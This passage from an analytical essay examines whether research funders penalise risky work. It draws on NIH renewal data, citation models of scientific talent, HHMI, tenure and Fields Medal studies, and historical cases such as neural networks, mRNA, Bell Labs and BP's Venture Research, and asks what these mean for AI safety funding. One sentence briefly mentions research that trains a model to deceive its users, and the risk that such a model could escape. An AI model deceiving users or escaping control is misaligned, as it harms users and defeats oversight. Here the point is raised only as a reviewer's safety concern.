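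Even at NIH, though, the result depends on the measure. Franzoni and Veugelers cite Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding that the agency prefers ideas seven to ten years old to both newer and older ones. That would favour a laboratory that waited until the new technique had been shown to work.

Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that studies of many institutions, using many different measures, consistently show a disadvantage for research with the features of breakthroughs. The studies agree that unconventional work usually fares worse, but they agree less about which kinds do, and most did not measure the chance of failure. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) similarly find that the evidence on NIH suggests a bias against risk but relies on proxies for it. Only Azoulay and Greenblatt's study and Gallo and Schmaling's experiment test risk separately from novelty, and the experiment involved no real grants.

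### Is the penalty too large?

Some penalty for changing fields may be deserved, because review panels may have noticed that such moves tend to go badly. Franzoni and Veugelers cite work by Hill and colleagues showing that the further scientists move from their earlier research, the less impact their new research tends to have. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that, among scientists whose grants were renewed, those who had pivoted went on to publish fewer papers.

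Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether the penalty is larger than it should be by comparing it across scientists and topics. A funder knows least about newcomers and very new topics, so it has the most to learn from funding them. It may have good reasons to discourage risk in general, but it would be odd to discourage it most where surprises are most likely. Yet on most measures the penalty was larger for scientists in their first R01 round and for those within ten years of their training. It was smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. The evidence on new topics is weaker. The penalty grew with novelty for pivoting and standing out, but not detectably for extreme outcomes or disruption. In the current abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt write only that the penalty "tends to be" sharper for novel research.

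Part of this has an innocent explanation. If a scientist with 20 good years behind them publishes a bad paper, a reviewer will probably put it down to luck. The same paper from a newcomer is stronger evidence of low ability, so a fair panel would hold it against them more. Because one of the measures depends on how badly a grant's worst paper did, this would look like an extra penalty for risk. The explanation fits the penalty for pivoting less well. That penalty puts newcomers in a difficult position, because they often have to change topics to show that they are independent of their former supervisors.

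Azoulay and Greenblatt's other test compares how grants performed after renewal. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they renew should outperform the safe ones. They did, when judged by how often patents cited the resulting papers. This held on all four measures, although for extreme outcomes it reversed after adjusting for the earlier round's productivity.

But the same pattern can appear when reviewers hold risky and safe grants to the same standard. Suppose reviewers know exactly how valuable each grant will be and renew any worth at least 4. All safe grants are worth 5, while half the risky grants are worth 10 and half are worth 2. The panel renews every safe grant and half of the risky ones. As in the NIH data, risky grants are renewed less often, but those renewed do better afterwards, even though the panel has made no mistake. A better test would compare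 risky and safe grants that only just won renewal, but researchers would need the review scores to identify them. Patents are also a narrow measure of value, particularly for basic research.

There is reasonably good evidence that risky projects are less likely to win renewal at NIH, but only suggestive evidence that the penalty is excessive. Azoulay and Greenblatt say only that it "may be excessive". NIH's separate programmes for risky research could in principle make up for caution elsewhere, but they are tiny. In 2021 they made 106 awards worth $329 million over five years, or about $66 million a year. That is 0.2% of the $32 billion that NIH spent on outside research.

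The effect of a rejection also depends on what the scientist does next. In *Intellectual Distance, Novelty, and Resource Allocation in Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) cite an estimate that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a study in which winning an NIH grant led to only about one extra paper over five years, partly because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Both findings can be true, because a scientist who gives up a risky idea and works on a safe one may publish just as many papers. Counting papers would then miss the loss of the risky project.

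### What might differ in AI safety

None of these data come from AI safety. The studies mostly concern biomedicine, and the broader European ones have no results specific to AI safety. Their findings can still suggest where to look for a penalty on risk.

AI safety is a young field, and many applicants have no long record of grants or highly cited papers. If review penalises newcomers more for taking risks, a larger share of researchers would face the heavier penalty in AI safety than in established fields. Those at small nonprofits also lack the affiliation with a well-known university that seems to have protected young applicants to the ERC. A reviewer who knows the field well might give less weight to these gaps. Reviewers in a small field may also know many of the applicants personally, which would help risk takers they think well of but not outsiders.

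AI safety also has few large funders. Azoulay and Greenblatt worry that NIH is so important in biomedicine that its caution affects other funders, because scientists design their projects with NIH in mind. A handful of foundations could have the same effect on academic AI safety research, even if each funds only a small part of it.

AI safety researchers may also face renewal decisions more often than NIH scientists. The NIH penalty appears when a panel decides whether to renew a grant, and Schmidt Sciences makes a similar decision about its AI safety projects every year. A researcher on yearly payments has to explain a bad start within months, while an NIH scientist usually has several years to recover from one.

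Cheap computational experiments should reduce the penalty, because applicants can often test a strange idea before seeking funding and show reviewers a first result. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that funding research in stages works best when projects can start small and produce quick tests, which they think is uncommon in the natural sciences. It may be more common in AI. Cheap experiments would not help an applicant whose theoretical idea takes three years to work out, or whose experiment needs a frontier company's unreleased model.

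Donors who fund a whole organisation avoid project panels. If the Novo Nordisk results are typical, this removes the meeting at which unusual proposals lose support. But the donor may still prefer organisations with a safe record, and the staff still have reason to be cautious because they must show the donor results the next year.

Reviewers in AI safety have another reason to reject risky proposals, because some of the research could do harm. A plan to train a model to deceive its users, so that researchers can study how to detect deception, might lose points because it is unlikely to work or because the model could get out. If the funder recorded only an overall score, researchers studying its files later could not tell which worry had lowered the score, and would count either one as a penalty for risk.

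## Do exceptional researchers do better work when given more freedom?

A risk penalty harms science most if a few people produce most of the important work and would do better work without the penalty. Citation records suggest that success is concentrated. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) followed 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper with 200 or more citations, and a fifth never wrote one with more than 20.

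### Talent, luck and the number of attempts

A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late, after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists usually wrote their most cited paper early or in mid-career, but the number of papers they wrote at each age was enough to explain this.

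Physicists with the same number of papers have records that differ more than luck alone would explain. Sinatra and colleagues therefore model a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is luck, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone, and Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant through a career. The logarithms of both follow bell curves, with a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so on this scale luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between papers.

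Q still makes a huge difference to who writes the most successful papers. The table shows what these estimates imply.

| Physicist's rank by Q | Q | Chance that a given paper gets 200 citations | Chance of at least one such paper in 50 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 | 1 in 5,700 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Top 16% | 4.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 9% |
| Top 2% | 6.3 | 1 in 230 | 20% | 35% |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 64 | 55% | 79% |

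The physicist in the bottom row has four times the median Q, but each of their papers is about 90 times as likely as a median physicist's to reach 200 citations. A funder would have to back about 90 median physicists to have the same chance of a hit. Yet even this physicist has a 45% chance of writing 50 papers without a hit. A funder can learn almost nothing from a single disappointing project, because 98% of this physicist's papers don't reach 200 citations. If the model is right, it makes sense to choose people carefully and then let them make many attempts.

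Extra attempts also benefit exceptional researchers more than others. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that going from 100 papers to 200 raises the expected citations of a physicist's most-cited paper by about seven if the physicist has a Q of 1.2, and by more than 50 if the physicist has a Q of 10.

Exceptional researchers are hard to identify early in their careers. One measure, Q, estimates a scientist's ability to produce highly cited papers. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and Q can be estimated fairly well from someone's first 20 papers. But the estimate uses ten years of citations to each paper, and with only five papers, the error due to luck is about as large as the real differences between physicists. Many people in AI safety have short records, and hardly anyone has 20 papers on the subject that are at least ten years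 old.

It is also unclear whether Q measures talent. Sinatra and colleagues don't know where it comes from, and suggest that education, the scientist's institution and the size of the field could all contribute. If a good laboratory is part of the reason for a high Q, a funder could raise another scientist's Q by paying for a better laboratory. The physicists in the study had also all stayed in research for 20 years, so the study leaves out people who were pushed out early, including any who failed at something risky.

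*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the data may not require a talent factor. In its starting model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations collect more. This model does not fit Sinatra and colleagues' findings, but the paper proposes an upgraded version that could. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same split between a personal factor and luck in other creative careers. This makes the pattern less likely to be specific to physics, but it doesn't settle whether talent is needed to explain it, since audiences copy one another too.

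A researcher's Q may also be less stable than the model assumes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes careers more accurately by letting this personal factor rise temporarily. A funder that waits for an impressive record could therefore support a researcher only after their best period has ended.

The model can't show whether freedom improves scientists' work, because it treats each scientist's Q as fixed. In the model, money can help only by paying for more attempts. Testing whether the terms of a grant matter requires comparing similar scientists funded on different terms.

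### Howard Hughes investigators and their peers

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed in the mid-1990s with scientists who held ordinary NIH grants. HHMI funds scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly forgiving, and scientists who fail a review keep some funding while they look for more. The NIH grants are shorter and tied to a specified project.

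Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators with several hundred NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a comparison with average NIH scientists would be misleading. They gave more weight to award winners whose records made them look like plausible HHMI choices, and compared how each group's output changed after the time of appointment.

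Based on the comparison, the HHMI scientists wrote 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also wrote 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment.

HHMI scientists published more papers of every kind, so their extra flops are weak evidence that they took more risks, although people often cite them. Roughly estimated, top papers became about 40% more common per paper written (1.96 / 1.39), while flops were about as common as before (1.35 / 1.39). Changes in subject are better evidence of exploration. The HHMI scientists' papers used newer keywords, and their topics moved further from their earlier work.

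It's hard to say which feature of HHMI produced the gains. Its selectors may have used information missing from publication records to spot scientists who were about to do their best work. Franzoni and Veugelers note that HHMI also gives longer grants, doesn't require preliminary results and doesn't expect early ones. These features depend on one another. A scientist with five years of funding can recover from a failed first year, but tolerance of failure helps little if the money runs out before a second attempt. HHMI appointments also bring prestige and generous budgets.

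To separate these causes, a funder would have to choose a group of scientists and then randomly assign them long or short grants. A foundation that copied HHMI's terms but chose people less well might get much less for its money. Still, a near doubling of top papers is a large effect, and it would be surprising if selection explained all of it after such a careful comparison.

### What researchers do when they are free to choose

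Most of the scientists in the Fast Grants survey said they would change their research significantly if they were unconstrained, and 62% said they would work outside their usual field. These are stated intentions, and it is easy to tell a sympathetic funder that one would be bolder. The survey also doesn't show whether the bolder work would be better.

Tenure gives a better idea of what researchers actually do. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US academics from five years before they got tenure to five years after. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic afterwards and a third dropped an old one, but almost all kept at least one earlier topic. Most seem to use the security to add a risky new topic to their existing work, a smaller change than Fast Grants recipients described.

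After tenure, academics' research became more novel, but they published fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, and those papers made up a smaller share of their output. In laboratory sciences they kept publishing at about the same rate, but in mathematics, economics and a few other fields output declined. Their most cited paper also tended to come before tenure, whereas in the comparison groups without tenure it came at random points, as Sinatra and colleagues' model predicts.

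Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway. Universities give tenure to people whose recent work has gone well, and part of that success is luck that won't all be repeated. Citation counts may also undervalue later work, since Franzoni and Veugelers report that novel papers take longer to become highly cited. But the share of top papers fell across many disciplines, so the results give little support to the idea that security alone improves research.

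Large grants don't always make established scientists more adventurous. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study by Veugelers and colleagues that compared winners of European Research Council grants with unsuccessful applicants over time. Winning had no detectable effect on the novelty of established scientists' work. Perhaps they already had enough money and security to do what they wanted.

### When prizewinners change subject

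The Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, offers one of the best ways to study exceptional researchers. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared medalists with "contenders" who had won other major mathematics prizes. The comparison works because luck helps decide who gets a medal. The medal is awarded every four years, and winners have to be under 40. Oded Schramm, who transformed part of probability theory, was born about three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002.

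Medallists and contenders published at similar rates until the medal year. After that, the medallists published less and also fell behind on other measures, such as citations and students trained. The prize is worth only about $15,000, so the money is unlikely to be the reason, but the medal's prestige opens up other opportunities. Medallists became much more likely to try unfamiliar subjects, often outside pure mathematics. Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the fall in output to this, because it takes longer to write a paper in a field you don't know.

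Whether this is a loss depends on what the medallists did instead. A mathematician who spends five years on an important problem in biology may publish very little mathematics, and the study's citation data cover only a limited set of journals. Another study, which Borjas and Doran cite, found that winners of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics became more productive, so prestige doesn't always reduce output.

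Hill and colleagues' work on scientists who change field suggests that moving to a new subject puts them at a disadvantage. Franzoni and Veugelers add that this "pivot penalty" appears to have grown over time, which could be because specialists have more to learn than they used to. People in the new field may also be slow to notice an outsider's work.

A funder looking for breakthroughs could accept an average penalty for changing field if people who changed were also more likely to do something extraordinary. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looked for this trade-off among students applying for PhDs in a new discipline. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation records. This is discouraging, though PhD students bring less expertise from their old field than a leading mathematician would.

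The same paper found that applicants who changed discipline were less likely to get in. A reference from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. The reference may only have reassured the admissions committee, but a contact in the field could also help the student prepare.

Differences in review and funding may explain why these results differ from HHMI's. HHMI gives scientists time but eventually reviews their work, and to stay they must produce something important. Tenured professors and medallists face no comparable deadline. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's argument that paying people regardless of results weakens their reason to work hard. The best arrangement may be to ignore early failure but judge the results after several years. HHMI scientists also got money to pursue their ideas, while tenure mainly provides security and the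 medal mainly prestige.

### A few large grants or many small ones?

Even a funder that can recognise exceptional people has to decide how much to give each of them. The differences between scientists in the table above are a reason to concentrate money on a few, but a scientist with twice the money doesn't usually do twice as much research.

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared the funding and scientific impact of university researchers in three disciplines in Canada. It measured impact by each researcher's number of papers, total citations, number of highly cited papers and citations to their most cited paper. All four measures rose with funding, but only weakly, and generally by less with each extra dollar. Researchers whose grants increased did not reliably have more impact afterwards. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis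 and Nielsen, 2020) reviewed two decades of such studies and found that many reported flat or diminishing returns to larger grants.

Whether a funder should give more money to its best researcher or fund someone else depends on how quickly returns diminish and how good the next candidate is. Suppose $1 million pays for 50 papers from any new grantee, but a second $1 million to the same person adds only ten, because one person can supervise only so many projects. If the first grantee has a Q of 10, those ten extra papers can be expected to include 0.16 papers with 200 citations. Giving the second $1 million to someone with a Q of 6.3 would be expected to produce 0.22, so the funder should spread the money. But if the next-best person has a Q of only 4, the expected number is 0.05, and the funder should give the first person more.

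Spreading money is more attractive when funders are unsure who is exceptional. A funder that backs one person and misjudges them gets very little, while one that backs ten has a better chance of including somebody outstanding. Spreading money also helps if it brings in people with different ideas, because their projects are less likely to fail together.

The Canadian evidence may not apply to AI research that needs a lot of computing power. If an experiment costs $2 million, none of ten separate $200,000 grants can pay for it, so the returns on a larger grant increase until it covers the experiment. A mathematician, by contrast, needs time, colleagues and perhaps some computing, so returns should diminish much sooner when a funder gives more money to one theorist than when it supports several.

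### Bringing mathematicians into AI safety

A grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2026 raises several of these questions. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI to work on AI safety. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reports his view that the best place for this work is inside a machine-learning laboratory. In September, Tsimerman announced an independent organisation, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), and became its scientific director.

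Coefficient Giving provided an initial $10 million, which it approved 12 days after first discussing the project, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) reports that MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. They will learn from people who build the most advanced models and work with them on ways to measure and reduce the risks.

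Borjas and Doran's results suggest that Tsimerman will publish less mathematics, partly because of the move to a new subject. Coefficient Giving presumably doesn't mind, since it is paying for work on AI safety. Hill and colleagues' results are more concerning, because they suggest that mathematicians' first papers on AI safety will have less impact than their papers in their own fields. Tsimerman is not a complete newcomer, having co-written a paper in 2025 on ways that AI could lead to human extinction, but some of the visiting faculty may be.

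AI safety could be an exception. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are used to starting without answers. Newcomers may also have less to catch up on in a young field. But a mathematician's advantage comes partly from knowing which problems are precise enough to solve. Many problems in AI safety aren't precise yet, so even a brilliant mathematician could spend a year formalising the wrong question.

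Sinatra and colleagues measured Q from a scientist's existing work and didn't test whether it stays the same when the scientist changes fields. If it does, even a few outstanding mathematicians could be worth a great deal to AI safety. They would still need many attempts, though, and a semester is enough for only one or two, whereas HHMI's scientists had years. The semester makes more sense as a short trial for people to find out whether they want to stay, and faculty who can return to a permanent job risk little by taking part.

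Although Coefficient Giving backed Tsimerman, its grant will also support up to 30 other people, and his reputation may matter most for persuading them to come. A Fields Medal is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence that its holder can recruit well or run an institute. None of the studies of prizes, tenure or HHMI tested those skills.

MAISI has at least planned for the problem of changing fields. Be Giant reports that MAISI will run seminars and working groups, teach participants the existing theory and collaborate with other AI safety organisations. It will also skip academic peer review when necessary and publish through blogs or lecture notes. That gives its researchers more freedom over what they publish and when. But newcomers are the most likely to repeat an old mistake without knowing it, so when their work skips peer review, they will depend on experienced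 colleagues to point it out.

MAISI has no research results to judge yet because its first full semester begins in January 2027. The first useful evidence will probably be how many participants keep working on AI safety after they go home. This will be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because mathematicians who sign up for a semester of AI safety may have been planning to change fields anyway. If more qualified people apply than MAISI has room for, it could choose some of them by lottery and compare what the lottery's winners and losers do next.

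## What do past cases show about different ways of paying for risky research?

Arguments about risky research often rely on famous cases, and in AI the usual example is neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, but for decades most funders preferred other approaches.

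### The Pentagon's favourite laboratories

In the late 1950s, the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Olazaran interviewed two former Navy officials for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). One recalled that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA spent its money on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. By one estimate, it supplied about three-quarters of all US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974.

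ARPA gave the researchers it liked a great deal of freedom. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. MIT's AI work had begun even more casually, when two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, made a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they helped supervise six graduate students. McCarthy soon developed LISP, a programming language whose ideas later influenced Java.

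ARPA came about as close as a government has to giving talented people money and leaving them alone, and this worked well for symbolic AI. But the laboratories it chose shared an approach, so researchers who rejected that approach didn't benefit. Rosenblatt, for example, never got ARPA money. One of the Navy officials thought this was because he offered good science without a large practical benefit. Symbolic AI researchers were better at selling their work, and Technology's Stories describes the pioneers of AI as "consummate promise makers".

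Olazaran's interviews suggest that neural network research lost funding before 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the book usually blamed for the field's collapse. Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the book appeared, and a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had lost its funding in 1966. *Perceptrons* proved that the simplest neural networks could not do some basic tasks, but Minsky and Papert said they wrote it partly because they thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. They may have been sincere, but they also worked on the approach that stood to gain if neural networks lost support.

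Some of Rosenblatt's difficulties had little to do with science. He had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to research with direct military uses. A Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, although this is hard to reconcile with the much smaller figures and earlier dates the Navy official gave. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

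It isn't clear that refusing him was a mistake. He wanted to build large machines, and the other Navy official thought these would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Nobody yet knew how to train networks with several layers, which are the useful kind. Officials have an interest in defending their old decisions, but they were probably right about the machines. Paying a few theorists might have been a better use of the money. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, needs only calculus, and researchers worked out versions of it in the 1970s, before it became popular in 1986. Earlier funding might have led to it some years sooner, though computers powerful enough to exploit it would still not have existed.

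### The Lighthill report and its effects

Britain's Science Research Council asked one outsider, James Lighthill, a distinguished specialist in fluid dynamics, to judge the whole field of AI. The overview in the *Lighthill 1973 Report* explains that the council wanted an unbiased view at a time when researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

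In his 1973 report, Lighthill was sceptical about most of AI and harshest about robots. British funding shrank afterwards, and serious work survived in only a few universities. Lighthill's main targets were robotics and symbolic AI, and most researchers had already abandoned neural networks by then, so the report damaged neural network research less directly than people sometimes suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, was a doctoral student in Edinburgh at the time and moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

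The report also influenced American funders. According to the National Research Council's history, the Pentagon set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics. SRI suffered most. Its researchers had switched to robotics after losing their funding for neural networks, and now they lost their robotics funding too. Funding for the three main university laboratories didn't fall much, but DARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results.

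DARPA was soon willing to fund risky research again, as long as it had a military purpose. In 1983 it committed $1 billion over ten years to a programme with three demonstration projects: an electronic assistant for pilots, a self-driving army vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles. About 60% of the money was for industry. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones, and a market for specialised AI computers that had grown up around the programme collapsed. Some of the underlying methods later became useful parts of ordinary software.

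Neural networks got much less money. In 1988 a study for DARPA proposed spending $390 million on them over eight years, and the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. According to Olazaran, DARPA's deputy director of research reportedly called the programme a gamble on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones did poorly on small problems, and admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support this. The belief turned out to be right, but the demonstration that convinced most of the field came in 2012, 24 years later. An honest review after 28 months would probably have found little evidence for it.

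### A small programme in Canada

Hinton moved to Canada in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, he approached the institute in the early 2000s to propose a programme on neural networks, which had gone out of fashion again. The programme began in 2004, and Hinton led it for ten years. Early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with him. The programme also started a summer school, which had 28 students in 2005 and has had more than 2,700 alumni since (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

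CIFAR funded a group of people with a shared interest for much longer than a normal grant would have, and it let them meet, argue and train students while most of their colleagues worked on something else. But these were established researchers. Hinton was already a Fellow of the Royal Society, and the members had university posts and other grants. Hinton and the other founders also had to propose the programme and get it approved. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later success would have happened without CIFAR. CIFAR describes this success on its own website but doesn't say there what became of its less successful programmes.

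Much of what made neural networks succeed came from people who weren't working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a contest for recognising objects in photographs by a large margin. They trained their network on chips designed for video games, using more than a million labelled images that another research group had collected. A funder in 1990 could not have bought the chips or the images, however strongly it believed in neural networks.

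Companies moved quickly once a public contest had removed much of the risk, and they paid for far more computing power than universities could. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013, and LeCun went to Facebook the same year. *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence* (Siegel, 2015) mentions a $400 million boost to the field from Google. Other early members of the CIFAR programme later held senior research jobs at Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm. Decades earlier, an IBM researcher had helped to organise the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, but by about 1960 an internal IBM report opposed broad support for it.

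### Katalin Karikó and messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions that a cell uses to make proteins. Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist who joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, wanted to use it as a medicine. Grant panels repeatedly rejected her proposals, and in 1995 the university demoted her. Franzoni and Veugelers cite the mRNA pioneers' trouble finding support as a reason to ask whether funders take enough risks.

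People had good reasons to doubt the idea in 1995, because synthetic mRNA broke down quickly and caused inflammation. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman found that they could avoid the inflammation by changing one of the molecule's building blocks. They published the result in 2005, after *Nature* had rejected it, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. The first two successful mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 both used a modification of this kind. The German company CureVac used unmodified mRNA, and its vaccine was only about 48% effective in its main trial, compared with about 95% for the two successful vaccines. The comparison isn't exact, because CureVac tested its vaccine later, against newer variants.

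Karikó kept going because colleagues found jobs for her in their departments and because Weissman had a funded laboratory. Some of that money originally came from NIH, whose panels wouldn't fund her directly. So a strict panel did less harm than it might have, because scientists with grants could spend part of them on someone they believed in. This arrangement is fragile, because a researcher whose friends had moved away or lost their own grants would have left science, and we wouldn't know about the case.

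### Bell Labs under a monopoly

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. AT&T could recover research costs through its customers' phone bills, so the money was steady and no competitor could undercut the company by spending less on research. Bell Labs staff invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon, a mathematician there, founded information theory in 1948. Bell Labs also helped start AI. According to the National Research Council's history, Shannon arranged for McCarthy and Minsky to spend part of 1953 there, and his name helped them win a $7,500 foundation grant for the 1956 workshop. From 1988, LeCun worked at Bell Labs on networks that learned to read handwritten digits.

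Bell Labs' managers assembled the group that invented the transistor because they wanted to replace the bulky, unreliable vacuum tubes in telephone equipment. The researchers had an unusual amount of time and freedom, but they were working on a problem that the company badly wanted to solve.

Bell Labs also had expensive failures. AT&T launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, in 1970 and found almost no customers. Bell Labs engineers spent years developing hollow metal pipes to carry long-distance calls, which optical fibre then made obsolete. As a monopoly, AT&T could absorb these losses, like the funder with 100 risky projects in the earlier example, but its customers paid for them and had no way to refuse.

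Other funders can't copy most of the conditions at Bell Labs. It could hire many of the best physicists and engineers in the country, in decades when there was a lot to discover about semiconductors. Under a legal settlement in 1956, AT&T also had to license its existing patents, which helped the transistor spread. A company without AT&T's monopoly or its licensing obligation might get much less from the same laboratory, or share much less of what it discovered.

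### BP's Venture Research

The clearest attempt to fund research without peer review was Venture Research, a programme that the oil company BP funded from 1980 to 1990 and the physicist Donald Braben ran. Applicants sent at most one page or telephoned. RAND's *Venture Research* reports that Braben's team considered about a tenth of the proposals potentially transformative and invited those applicants for long conversations. *Book Review Scientific Freedom by Don Braben* adds that funding lasted three years at a time and that renewal depended mainly on whether the work was still challenging.

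BP's programme did have minimal peer review, because the board insisted on it. Nintil's *Review Scientific Freedom* quotes Braben's description of this "farcical, vestigial form of peer review". After deciding whom to fund, the team consulted one expert, whom the applicant had chosen as likely to be supportive. Even these experts often declined to endorse the project, but the board funded it every time.

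Braben says that 14 of the 26 groups made a transformative discovery. Dolgin reports in *Grants without peer review?* that peer reviewers had previously turned down all but one of the 26 projects. These figures would be extraordinary if correct, but nearly all the public information about the programme comes from Braben, including the books on which RAND based its summary. The basic figures also vary. RAND gives a budget of £20 million for about 30 researchers and small teams, while the book review gives £30 million for 26 groups.

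Venture Research's success rate seems too high by Braben's own standard for greatness. He estimates that the whole world had about 300 transformative researchers in the 20th century, or about 30 per decade. The book review lists 13 discoveries from Venture Research, made by 26 researchers. One small programme would therefore have found almost as many transformative researchers in ten years as the whole world should have produced. Braben more likely applied a looser standard to the people he had funded.

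Some of the researchers BP funded were certainly very good. Jeff Kimble did important work on unusual states of light, and Martyn Poliakoff became a leader in making chemistry less polluting. Others are harder to assess. Braben praised a project by Stan Clough and Tony Horsewill as at least a milestone in physics, but Nintil found little trace of it in later work. A few researchers, including the Nobel laureate Dudley Herschbach, were already famous and would probably have done good work without BP.

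An independent evaluation would start with everyone Braben interviewed and compare those he funded with those he nearly funded. Nobody seems to have published one. The blog post *Venture research and diversity* says that its author could not find even a full list of the winners, or the names of the two people who chose them with Braben. Only two of the 26 researchers it found credited with discoveries were women, both on the same project, and its author worries that choosing people by interview favours those who resemble the interviewers. The list of 26 doesn't show how many women applied, so it can't show whether the interviews had that effect. Braben told Dolgin that funding people with enough ambition will always produce something valuable ("You can't fail"), but if that is so, no result could count against his method.

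Still, the programme was cheap enough to be worth repeating even if Braben exaggerates. He proposes a US version that would start 12 projects a year, each costing about $400,000 a year. All would run for at least three years, half for at least six and a quarter for nine, so 63 would eventually be running at once, at a total cost of about $25 million a year. If half succeeded, as Braben expects, each transformative discovery would cost about $4 million. If only one in ten did, each would cost about $21 million, which could still be good value for a discovery as important as mRNA vaccines.

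Lighthill and Braben both had the power to judge fields they did not work in. Nintil suggests that this distance helped Braben, because he had no stake in the fields' accepted ideas and did not compete with the applicants. The same could be said of Lighthill, yet his judgement helped to shrink a field. The main difference was that Braben could only add money to projects that others had rejected, so a mistake would lose BP a few hundred thousand pounds. Lighthill was advising the main public funder of British university science, and if he was wrong, researchers had few other sources of funding.

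### Cold fusion and Jan Hendrik Schön

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. If they had been right, it would have been one of the most valuable discoveries in history. They had paid for the first experiments themselves and then applied for a federal grant. One of the reviewers, Steven Jones, was working on a related idea nearby, and worry about who would get the credit helped push the University of Utah to announce early.

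Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and within about two months most physicists had concluded that the claim was wrong. Utah had meanwhile provided $5 million for a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991. A panel advising the US Department of Energy recommended against any special programme but was open to modest grants for well-designed experiments through the normal system.

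Fleischmann had much in common with the scientists in the other cases. He was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an excellent record, he persisted while colleagues ridiculed him, and he found a patient private backer. A company linked to Toyota gave him and Pons a laboratory in France, which ran until 1998 without producing evidence that convinced other scientists. Someone comparing Fleischmann and Hinton in the early 1990s by reputation, persistence and unpopularity would have had little reason to prefer Hinton.

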